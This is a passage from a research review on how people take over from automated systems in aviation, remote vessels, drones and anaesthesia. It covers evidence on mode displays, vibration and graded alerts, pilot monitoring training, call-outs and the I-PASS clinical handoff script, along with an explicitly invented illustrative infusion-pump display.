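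The display helped most when the aircraft was approaching one of its limits. In one scenario, air traffic control demanded a descent so steep that the autopilot would eventually stop following it to prevent excessive speed. Pilots with the display recognized this 40 seconds sooner on average than pilots without it. In a climb that the aircraft could not sustain, they recognized the problem 61 seconds sooner. Both scenarios involve indirect mode changes, which pilots without the display have to predict by mental arithmetic.

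The new display did not clearly help when another instrument already showed the problem. In a scenario much like the MD-88 altitude overshoot that Rushby analyzed, pilots watched the altitude readout as usual, and those with the new display strayed 46 feet less, which could easily be chance. When another pilot dialed in the wrong altitude, those with the display strayed 117 feet more, which could also be chance. Predictions therefore seem most useful for events that pilots could not otherwise see coming.

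### Vibration, movement and sound

All of these displays require the pilot to look at them. In *Good vibrations*, Sklar and Sarter (1999) tested a cue that pilots can feel, a small vibrating device worn on the wrist. They put 21 flight instructors in a simulator whose automation changed modes without a command. A third of the instructors had only the usual visual labels, a third had only the vibrating device, and a third had both.

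Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000) reports that the instructors with only visual labels noticed 83% of the changes, while the other two groups noticed nearly all of them. Those who felt vibrations usually responded about a second sooner, and in one case after about two seconds instead of five. The vibrations helped most when the instructors were busiest, and did not interfere with their other tasks. However, the instructors sometimes missed a vibration when they were moving the aircraft's controls with the arm wearing the device. This is a serious weakness because the cue may come just as a pilot is taking over.

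A vibration can carry only a little information. Sarter's *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* describes an experiment in which vibrations on the inner and outer wrist signaled two kinds of mode change, and participants misread 7 of 168 cues (4%). In a companion experiment, a brighter annunciator and a strip of light along the bottom of the screens also improved detection. Pilots almost never confused the colors for the two kinds of change, but they still missed many changes. A follow-up found that such lights are harder to notice against a moving background of similar colors, as on modern cockpit displays.

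Later experiments used other tasks, so they support parts of this result without replicating it. Hancock, Mercado and colleagues (2013), in *Improving target detection in visual search through the augmenting multi-sensory cues*, found that touch and sound cues helped 60 people find visual targets faster. In the driving-like task in *Interplay of Tactile and Visual Guidance Cues under Multimodal Workload*, people kept following touch cues under a heavy workload, but receiving the same message by touch and sight together disrupted their main task. This fits the 1999 experiment, in which adding vibration to the visual label worked no better than vibration alone. Cun (2025) describes the value of combined alarms as still debated, since they attract attention but can take longer to process.

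*Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications* compares five ways of alerting someone who is busy monitoring aircraft. Color attracted attention less effectively than movement, even when the color was animated, and some alerts went unnoticed. Nobody missed an alert when a pulsating box or concentric circles marked the aircraft, or when the background dimmed. The circles and the dimming were intrusive, so the pulsating box was the best compromise.

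Sound reaches people wherever they are looking, but it disappears once it has played. Sarter cites an experiment by Latorella in which people were slower to acknowledge an interruption if they were already listening to something. A tone therefore works best when it directs attention to a message that stays on the screen.

The participants in the vibration experiment also knew that mode changes would occur. *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (2009), a meta-analysis of 35 simulator studies, found that pilots' expectations strongly affected whether they missed a rare event. An unprepared pilot would probably miss more than 17% of changes on a visual display, so vibration could help more. But no one has shown how well pilots would respond after months of feeling vibrations that mostly didn't matter.

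### Force as a signal

When a person and a machine share a steering wheel, the force on it can show what the machine is trying to do. In a simple design,

$$\tau = K(\theta_m - \theta)$$

where *τ* is the turning force on the wheel, *θ*<sub>m</sub> is the angle the machine wants, *θ* is the wheel's actual angle, and *K* sets the strength of the guidance. Suppose *K* is 0.2 newton-meters per degree and the machine wants to steer 10 degrees to the right. A driver holding the wheel straight feels 2 newton-meters pushing to the right, without having to look at anything.

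De Winter objected that if the driver turns the wheel 10 degrees, the force disappears, just as it would if the system had switched off. A clear push is also ambiguous, because the driver can't tell whether the system has detected an obstacle or misread a lane marking, and a crosswind might feel much the same. A light that stays on while the guidance is active would show that the system hasn't switched off, but not what caused a push.

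A control column that shakes before a stall avoids most of these problems because the shaking has only one meaning. It warns the pilot of danger but does not show what the automation is set to do.

### Advance warnings and their cost

The best time to tell people about a handover is before it happens, but a system that predicts its own failures will sometimes be wrong. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that an infusion pump checks once a minute during a four-hour operation for signs that it is about to lose the brain signal, and the signal fails once. If the software predicts that failure but also gives a false warning in 2% of the other 239 checks, the anesthesiologist gets about five false warnings and one correct one.

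Raising the threshold would reduce the false warnings but delay or suppress the true one. A graded alert can avoid this trade-off. Sarter describes "likelihood alarms", which rate a failure as possible, probable or certain. With these alarms, people under a heavy workload made better decisions about whether to interrupt what they were doing than they did with ordinary on-off alarms. The pump could show "possible" silently on the screen and use a sound only for "probable".

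Alerts also differ in whether people can postpone them. In a 1999 study by McFarlane that Sarter also cites, when people had to attend to an interruption immediately, they dealt with it promptly but made more errors in the task they had left. When they could postpone the interruption, they were more accurate on continuous tasks but risked responding too late. A designer could let a clinician postpone a warning about a falling signal, but not an alarm for a controller that has already stopped.

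A likelihood alarm shows how likely it is that something has gone wrong. Showing how likely a controller's next dose is to be right would be harder, particularly if the controller is a learned model. A displayed confidence of 90% is useful only if about nine in ten doses given that figure are right, and the figure may be least accurate for unusual patients, for whom the clinician needs it most.

Adding more signals also makes them compete with one another. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) recommends giving each important signal a distinct sound, shape or pattern, and showing current values alongside past and expected ones. For example, a marathon runner's resting heart rate may be low enough to keep setting off a hospital alarm, and a nurse who can see the patient's usual rate will know that the alarm's limit is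 wrong for that patient. The paper bases this guidance on a literature review and feedback from practitioners, not on an experiment showing fewer errors.

### Supervising boats and drones from a distance

In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) used a vision-language model, which interprets images and writes text, to keep a boat safe between an alert and the moment when an operator on shore took over. The model used the view from the boat's camera to choose one of up to 15 short paths across the water, or to stay put. Earlier experiments with inland vessels suggest that a takeover may take more than 20 seconds.

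In each of five sessions, the boat encountered a buoy with the flag that means divers are in the water. The researchers triggered the alert by hand. The model took about 30 seconds to choose a path and explain it in a few lines of text. The operator could override the model with a joystick at any time, and eventually took control and steered to the dock.

The operators thought aloud during the run and gave interviews afterward. They needed an explicit, permanent indication of who was in control. Switching between the map and the camera picture split their attention, so they wanted the hazard and the planned path drawn on the camera picture. They preferred short phrases to dense text and wanted to know when the system had last detected the hazard.

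Five sessions can reveal problems but can't show how common they are. If only 55% of all operators wanted a feature, all five participants would still ask for it in about one study in 20. A problem that affects one operator in five would not appear in about a third of such studies. The study also used only one scenario and didn't compare the display with another. Christensen and colleagues call the findings formative, meaning they can guide the next design but don't show that it works.

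Their other tests are a reason to be careful with explanations. On 40 harbor scenes, the best model chose a path that human raters found acceptable 68% of the time. Models that missed the hazard sometimes still gave sensible-sounding advice, such as slowing down and keeping clear. An operator who reads only the advice can't tell whether the model saw the divers' flag. A short label on the picture, showing what the model detected and where, would be easier to check.

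The number of machines also limits what a display can do. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave six experienced drone pilots a headset that showed their drones flying in a miniature city. The drones followed fixed pathfinding rules. If a pilot took over a drone, every view marked it as manual in the same way. At several points, the researchers hid the display and asked about the drones' status. Scores fell from 0.86 out of 1 with five drones to 0.63 with ten and 0.61 with fifteen. This study had no comparison display either, so it can't show whether the consistent marking helped. But it suggests that even a carefully designed display would not let one anesthetist keep close track of many operating rooms.

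### An illustration: one infusion display

The following display is an invented, untested example. It belongs to a pump that uses a fixed algorithm to give propofol to a 70 kg patient. Rates are in mg/kg/h. If the brain signal fails, the pump keeps infusing at the last rate.

| Time | Message on the screen | Other signal |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | COMPUTER ADJUSTS PROPOFOL. Target BIS 50, now 51. Rate 6.0, limit 10.0. | None |
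| 10:12 | COMPUTER ADJUSTS PROPOFOL. Signal quality 60% and falling. Below 50%, the rate will stay fixed and a clinician must take over. Check forehead electrode. | Soft tone |
| 10:14 | NOBODY IS ADJUSTING PROPOFOL. Brain signal lost. Rate fixed at 6.0. Last reliable BIS 52. Past 10 minutes: 70 mg. Press to take control. | Alarm and wrist vibration |
| 10:15 | CLINICIAN ADJUSTS PROPOFOL. Rate 6.0. No brain signal. Automatic control will not restart by itself. | Alarm stops |
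| 10:19 | CLINICIAN ADJUSTS PROPOFOL. Signal steady for 1 minute, BIS 58. Enter any propofol given by hand. Automatic control would start at 6.0 and then increase. Restart? | Soft tone |
| 10:20 | COMPUTER ADJUSTS PROPOFOL. Target BIS 50, now 57. Rate 6.1, limit 10.0. | Soft tone |

The first line would always show who is in control and describe what that means instead of naming a mode. It would sit right beside the BIS number, since the nurses in the Zurich eye-tracking study mostly ignored the panels about the automation. A small graph would show BIS over the past ten minutes and the controller's forecast.

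At 10:14, the computer has stopped and no one has taken over yet. A label such as "manual" would wrongly suggest that a person is already in charge. The pump also shouldn't present a guess about people as fact, which Autoland did when it broadcast that two capable pilots were incapacitated. So the pump shows a clinician in control only after someone has pressed the button. If nobody pressed it, the alarm would have to get louder and eventually reach a colleague.

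Unlike Neckebroek's sedation computer, this pump waits for confirmation before it restarts, so that the clinician can first enter any doses given by hand. But a distracted clinician may leave the patient on a fixed rate long after the signal has recovered, so the 10:19 message would have to repeat. Cautery may also cause many brief dips in the signal, and if the 10:12 warning tone sounded for each one, people would soon learn to ignore it. The pump could wait to sound the tone until signal quality had been falling for half a minute, but the warning would then be shorter.

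With a learned controller, most of these messages could stay the same. The forecast at 10:19 would be harder to produce, because the designer would have to run the model on a simulated patient to see what it would probably do next.

### Which practices have the best evidence

This ranking gives the most weight to tests of whether trained people noticed or anticipated a change, and the least to measures of gaze and opinion. None of the tests measured accidents or harm to patients.

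| Rank | Practice | Evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Announcing a mode change by vibration or movement | People detected more changes, often sooner | They were expecting changes |
| 2 | Showing the predicted path and next mode | Pilots anticipated two limits 40 and 61 seconds sooner | Eight pilots, and no clear gain in some scenarios |
| 3 | Naming the behavior instead of the control mode | Pilots better understood present and future behavior | Groups differed in experience |
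| 4 | Highlighting the values under automatic control | Participants called out more changes | They watched recordings and weren't flying |
| 5 | Grading alerts by likelihood | People made better decisions about interruptions | Not tested on handovers |
| 6 | Moving the annunciator to the control panel | Shorter fixations and smaller pupils | No measure of detection |
| 7 | Always showing who is in control | Operators needed it in five sessions | No comparison display |

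A practice can rank low because it is untested, even if it is a good idea. Always showing who is in control takes up one line of the screen and is unlikely to do harm if the line is accurate, so designers have little reason to wait for a large trial before including it. Vibration alerts rank higher but need more testing before hospitals adopt them, since clinicians often have their hands busy and may already carry phones and pagers that vibrate. Force on a shared control is not in the ranking because the driving experiments can't separate its value as a signal from the benefit of keeping the driver's hands on the wheel.

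## Training and crew procedures for handovers

A display can show that a pump has stopped responding to the patient's condition, but the clinician still has to know what that means and be able to take over. Training can teach people how the automation works and how to monitor it, do the task by hand and cope with surprise. Crew procedures, such as calling out mode changes, are meant to make good monitoring a habit. Most of the evidence comes from airline pilots using autopilots that follow fixed rules.

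### Understanding the automation

On most airliners, the autopilot won't turn the aircraft until it reaches a certain height, and no display shows what that height is. If a pilot takes off toward a hill and immediately sets the autopilot to turn away from it, the aircraft will at first keep climbing straight ahead.

In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain cases like this one and analyzed 178 usable questionnaires. Every pilot got the takeoff case and two of the other four.

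| What the aircraft did | Why | Pilots who gave only acceptable explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Flew through the radio beam to the runway | The turn was too sharp for the autopilot's limits | 83% |
| Kept climbing after the pilot set a lower altitude | The autopilot was already in capture mode and ignored the change | 49% |
| Didn't turn after takeoff | It was still below the height at which turns are allowed | 48% |
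| Didn't join the approach to a new runway | The change left a gap in the programmed route | 29% |
| Missed an altitude restriction in a programmed descent | Hidden calculations depend on position, speed and height | 21% |

Pilots did best with the radio beam, probably because a pilot steering by hand could overshoot the beam for the same reason. Nothing in manual flying corresponds to a mode that stops accepting new altitudes. The two hardest cases depend on how the flight management computer stores and uses data, which pilots can't see.

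The captains averaged about 10,900 flight hours and the first officers 2,400, but neither rank nor hours predicted how well a pilot did, and neither did the source of their automation training. Pilots' opinions about how reliable, predictable, complex and understandable the systems were accounted for 29% of the variation in the number of acceptable explanations. Those who found the flight management system more predictable explained its behavior better. This is probably because knowing the system's rules makes it seem predictable, so simply telling trainees that it is predictable would achieve little.

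Mauro and colleagues recommend teaching what each mode controls, what data it uses, what its target is, and what it does when it reaches or misses that target. Users of the sedation computer would learn that it controls the propofol dose, uses the brain signal, aims for a BIS of 50, and returns to automatic control whenever a lost signal recovers. The skills to train listed in the FAA's *ACT ARC Recommendation 15-11* (2015) include identifying each autothrottle mode and its effect on the aircraft's performance, which the Asiana trainee could not do for HOLD.

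The questionnaire didn't test any training, so the best controlled evidence is still the experiment by Feary and colleagues, in which a computer lesson improved MD-11 pilots' understanding of the vertical modes. The groups in that experiment differed in flying experience, but the questionnaire results suggest that this may matter less than expected.

### Learning to monitor

Training pilots to monitor requires more than telling them to look at their instruments more often. Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020), in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, argue that monitoring is sense-making rather than scanning. In their approach, the pilot picks a question that matters now, such as whether the aircraft can slow down in time for the next restriction, finds the evidence, and decides whether anyone needs to act.

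In *The Effects of Training and Flight Director Use on Pilot Monitoring Performance*, Billman, Mumaw and colleagues (2021) taught this method to 19 Boeing 737 first officers in a one-hour lesson. Trainees watched a video of another pilot monitoring a flight, described what that pilot should have done, and practiced deciding what to tell a colleague. Before and after the lesson, they flew simulated descents alongside a pilot who was secretly following a script. The 15 test events included a false glideslope, a wrong altimeter setting and several inappropriate autopilot modes.

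The average score rose from 2.80 to 3.23 out of 4 (p = 0.004). Thirteen pilots improved, five got worse and one stayed the same. Half of the scenarios turned out to be harder than the others. Pilots who started with the harder half improved by 0.68 points, and those who flew it second improved by 0.11. If difficulty alone had affected the scores, the second group's should have fallen.

But the study had no untrained group, so practice may explain some or all of the gain. By the second session, the pilots had spent an hour with a colleague who kept making mistakes and had learned that the study was about monitoring, which would make most people more watchful.

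In *Initial Measures Show Web-Delivered Learning Module Improves Pilots' Monitoring & Anticipation*, Billman, Corry and colleagues (2025) tested a later version of the lesson that runs on a laptop. Two days after the lesson, 38 airline pilots averaged 80.0% on a multiple-choice test, up from 53.9% before it. The gain was largest, about 34 percentage points, on concepts that the lesson had introduced. This study had no control group either, and the researchers consider it a critical open question whether the gains would carry over to a simulator.

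Pilots' visual scanning is hard to train directly because nobody has established where they should look. In the FAA-funded report *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, Sarter (2024) concludes that researchers still have large gaps in their knowledge of effective scanning, and that existing guidance mostly describes desired outcomes without explaining how to achieve them.

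Pilots in a crew also need to divide the work. Jarvis tracked the eyes of 17 Boeing 737 crews during simulated arrivals. The table shows how many seconds each pilot spent looking at two displays in a segment of just over six minutes.

| Display | Pilot | Autopilot off | Autopilot on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude (nose and wing position) | Flying | 213 | 48 |
| | Monitoring | 59 | 40 |
| Navigation | Flying | 18 | 53 |
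| | Monitoring | 36 | 51 |

With the autopilot on, both pilots moved their attention from attitude to navigation, so the second pilot did not make up for what the first had stopped watching. British guidance is that pilots should monitor the instruments as they would when flying by hand, but Jarvis thinks this may be unrealistic. Giving each pilot different things to watch might work better, but the experiment didn't test this.

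### Keeping manual skill

Pilots stay in practice by flying approaches with the autopilot off, in a simulator or on suitable real flights. They may need more practice at the mental work of flying than at handling the controls. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' instrument scanning and control of the aircraft were mostly intact, even when they rarely practiced. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are normally automated, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognizing a failed instrument.

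Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these cognitive tasks. This suggests that active supervision may preserve some of the skill that a takeover requires. But the experiment tested each pilot at only one point in their career, so it can't show how much skill any pilot had lost, which is what Bainbridge's argument is about.

Sarter describes a study of 51 pilots in which long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings and so get less practice, flew a manual approach less accurately than short-haul pilots. The long-haul pilots also scanned their instruments in a different pattern, so it is unclear whether they were out of practice at handling the controls or at scanning the instruments.

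A small controlled experiment suggests that feedback on eye movements can help pilots fly manually. In *Improving Airline Pilots' Visual Scanning and Manual Flight Performance through Training*, seven pilots received feedback on their own performance and gaze and watched an eye-tracking video from one of the most accurate pilots, while seven others received general guidelines on monitoring. The feedback group then flew a manual approach better, and their scanning became more like that of the best pilots. With seven pilots per group, the size of the benefit is very uncertain, and flying an approach by hand is only part of taking over from an autopilot that has just failed.

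The most discussed recent evidence of skill loss comes from medicine and involves a learned model. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centers introduced AI to point out possible polyps on the screen. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

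This result is worrying because it concerns real patients and experienced doctors. But the study was observational, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the drop. Endoscopy also differs from a takeover task because the doctor controls the instrument throughout, has no deadline of a few seconds, and loses only a second opinion when the AI is off. The study supports the idea that routine help can weaken a person's own search for problems, but it doesn't show how well an anesthesiologist would take control of a failed pump.

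### Practicing surprise

Pilots train for emergencies regularly, but they often know which emergency is coming. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 airline pilots in a simulator, presenting emergencies both as they appear in training and unexpectedly. The pilots responded consistently to the familiar versions, but their responses to the unexpected ones varied much more and were sometimes late. A pilot can therefore pass every scheduled test without being ready for the same emergency on an ordinary flight.

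The obvious remedy is to make practice less predictable. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues, 2018), 20 pilots practiced handling aircraft control problems in a simulator, half with varied problems that came without warning and half with predictable ones. The first group did better in a later test that took them by surprise. This is the most direct controlled evidence for this kind of training, but the groups were small, and the pilots were dealing with an aircraft that was hard to control, not with a confusing autopilot.

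General advice on how to think under uncertainty has done less well. In *Training sensemaking for the modern flight deck*, 14 airline crews faced an ambiguous situation in a simulator. Training alone did not produce the intended behaviors and sometimes produced the opposite. A second aid tested in the same experiment led crews to plan more for things that might go wrong. The training result is a reason to be cautious about the NASA lessons, which teach a related way of thinking and whose trainees have not yet been compared with untrained pilots.

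How pilots perceive a surprise may also affect how well they handle it. In an experiment that Sarter summarizes, 16 airline pilots faced an engine failure just after takeoff in a simulator. Those who saw the event as exceeding their ability to cope scanned the instruments more randomly and flew worse. Practice might help by making such events seem manageable, but the pilots who felt more threatened could also have been weaker to begin with, and right to feel that way.

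### Calling out mode changes

In a spoken call-out, one pilot announces a mode change and the other confirms it. According to the FAA's *ACT ARC Recommendation 16-3*, a 2016 proposal from an advisory committee, Airbus and Boeing recommend announcing mode changes but leave airlines to write their own procedures. The Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF ALAR Briefing Note 1.4* (2000) includes mode changes among its standard calls and advises a pilot to prompt a colleague who omits a call.

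Some airlines didn't require these call-outs. The Australian accident investigation agency, ATSB (2015), identified this as a safety issue at Virgin Australia, which had changed its policy in June 2013. ATSB was satisfied with the new policy, but the policy change alone doesn't show that pilots missed fewer mode changes afterwards.

In *Mode Monitoring and Call-Outs* (2006), Björklund and colleagues tracked the eyes of twelve professional pilots on a simulated one-hour flight from Amsterdam to London. Sarter reports 418 mode changes, about 35 per flight. Pilots visually checked 47% of them on the annunciator within 10 seconds and 13% in the next 10 seconds, and never checked the other 40%. They were no better at checking changes that the automation had made by itself.

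The flying pilot checked 56% of the mode changes and the other pilot 65%. The 40% figure is close to the average share the two pilots missed, so it probably counts each pilot separately, and the share that both missed may be much smaller. Still, crews are supposed to read each change from the display, and they often did not. They relied little on the annunciator and kept track of the autopilot in other ways. For example, a pilot who has just pressed a button can call out the expected mode without looking, which satisfies the procedure but doesn't confirm that the autopilot is in that mode.

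If pilots called out every change, thirty-five changes in an hour would mean a spoken exchange about every 100 seconds. Airlines told the FAA's working group on automation that calling out every change was a burden, and observers on real flights saw pilots miss or deliberately skip calls when they were busy. Some airlines required a call for every change, then dropped or amended the rule.

Berman and Dismukes (2010), in *Designing a Better Error Trap*, recorded how crews worked on 60 real flights at three airlines. They counted 899 departures from procedure, including 211 omitted call-outs. Pilots omitted or delayed the call due 1,000 feet before each assigned altitude 137 times. Crews caught only about 6% of the lapses in monitoring. First officers caught 12% of the deviations that captains made while flying, and captains caught 28% of those that first officers made. An observer in the cockpit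 can't tell whether a pilot who said nothing missed the problem or chose not to mention it, and these two failures would need different training.

A call can also be wrong. The NTSB describes an MD-82 that crashed after taking off from Madrid with its flaps retracted. The first officer had called out the proper flap setting instead of the one indicated. Even a correct call does not prove understanding, as the Asiana crew's calls of "hold" showed.

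The FAA document suggests combining methods. Crews could point to routine changes or check them silently, and call out changes that are unexpected or happen in critical phases such as an aborted landing. This would reduce talking, but a pilot can only call out an unexpected change after noticing it. Silence could therefore mean either that nothing unusual has happened or that nobody has seen it, whereas if pilots were supposed to announce every change, a colleague could tell from a missing call that something was wrong.

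### Handoffs between clinicians

The clearest case of recorded errors falling after a handover procedure was introduced comes from hospitals, where doctors hand over patients at the end of a shift. I-PASS is a script for this conversation, named after its five parts. The outgoing doctor covers illness severity, a patient summary, an action list, and situation awareness, which means what might happen and what to do about it. The incoming doctor then repeats the main points back, which is called synthesis by the receiver.

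Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, studied nine hospitals that introduced the I-PASS handoff program for doctors training in pediatrics. They compared the six months before the program with six months after it, across 10,740 admissions.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
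| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that was not preventable | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23%. Preventable harm fell by 30%, or about one fewer harmful event for every 71 admissions. Handoffs still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

The before-and-after study had no comparison group of hospitals, so other improvements made in the same period could explain part of the fall in errors. However, there was little change in harm that better communication could not have prevented, which makes a general improvement in care or a change in record-keeping a less likely explanation. The reduction in errors was statistically significant at six of the nine hospitals. The program also included training, observation by senior doctors and a publicity campaign, so the study can't isolate the script's effect.

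A doctor handing over a patient knows when the shift ends and can prepare, while an automated controller may stop and hand over control without warning. The doctor also has minutes to explain and can answer questions, including ones that nobody anticipated. When the incoming doctor repeats the plan, the outgoing doctor can hear a misunderstanding and correct it. A pump can require someone to press a button, but pressing it doesn't show that the person understands the situation.

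I-PASS is more likely to help when one person hands a running machine over to another. A nurse going off shift could tell the next one which of the ventilator's controllers are on, what has changed overnight and what would make the automation stop. The FAA document similarly recommends a formal briefing for pilots returning from a break, with required items on the status of the aircraft's systems. Such briefings could prevent some confusion before a sudden takeover, but they would not make the takeover slower or easier.

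### Errors, test scores and confidence

Of the training and procedures above, only I-PASS has been linked to fewer errors in real work. The table sorts the others by what the researchers measured.

| Measure | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator performance | One-hour monitoring lesson | 2.80 to 3.23 out of 4, no untrained group |
| | Individual feedback on gaze | Better manual approach, seven pilots per group |
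| | Unpredictable emergencies | Better response to surprise, ten pilots per group |
| | Sensemaking training for crews | No intended change from training alone |
| Answers to questions | Computer lesson on MD-11 modes | Better understanding than without the lesson |
| | Web lesson on monitoring | 54% to 80% correct, no control group |
| Opinion only | Earlier web module on monitoring | Survey of 20 participants |

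*The Sensemaking Model for Airline Pilot Training*, in the last row, reports participants' survey answers about the design of a lesson. These answers can help improve a course but can't show whether anyone monitors better after taking it.

None of the closed-loop anesthesia and ventilation trials described earlier tested the effect of staff training. A useful experiment would randomly assign clinicians to different types of training, make the controller fail without warning in a simulator, and record what the clinicians believed the controller was doing and how long the simulated patient took to stabilize.

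Pilots' confidence in their knowledge of automation is a poor substitute for testing it. In the study by Mauro and colleagues, fewer than 5% of pilots said they knew little about aircraft automation, yet most could not properly explain why an aircraft had not responded to a change of runway. Captains rated the flight management system as more understandable than first officers did, but were no better at explaining what it had done.
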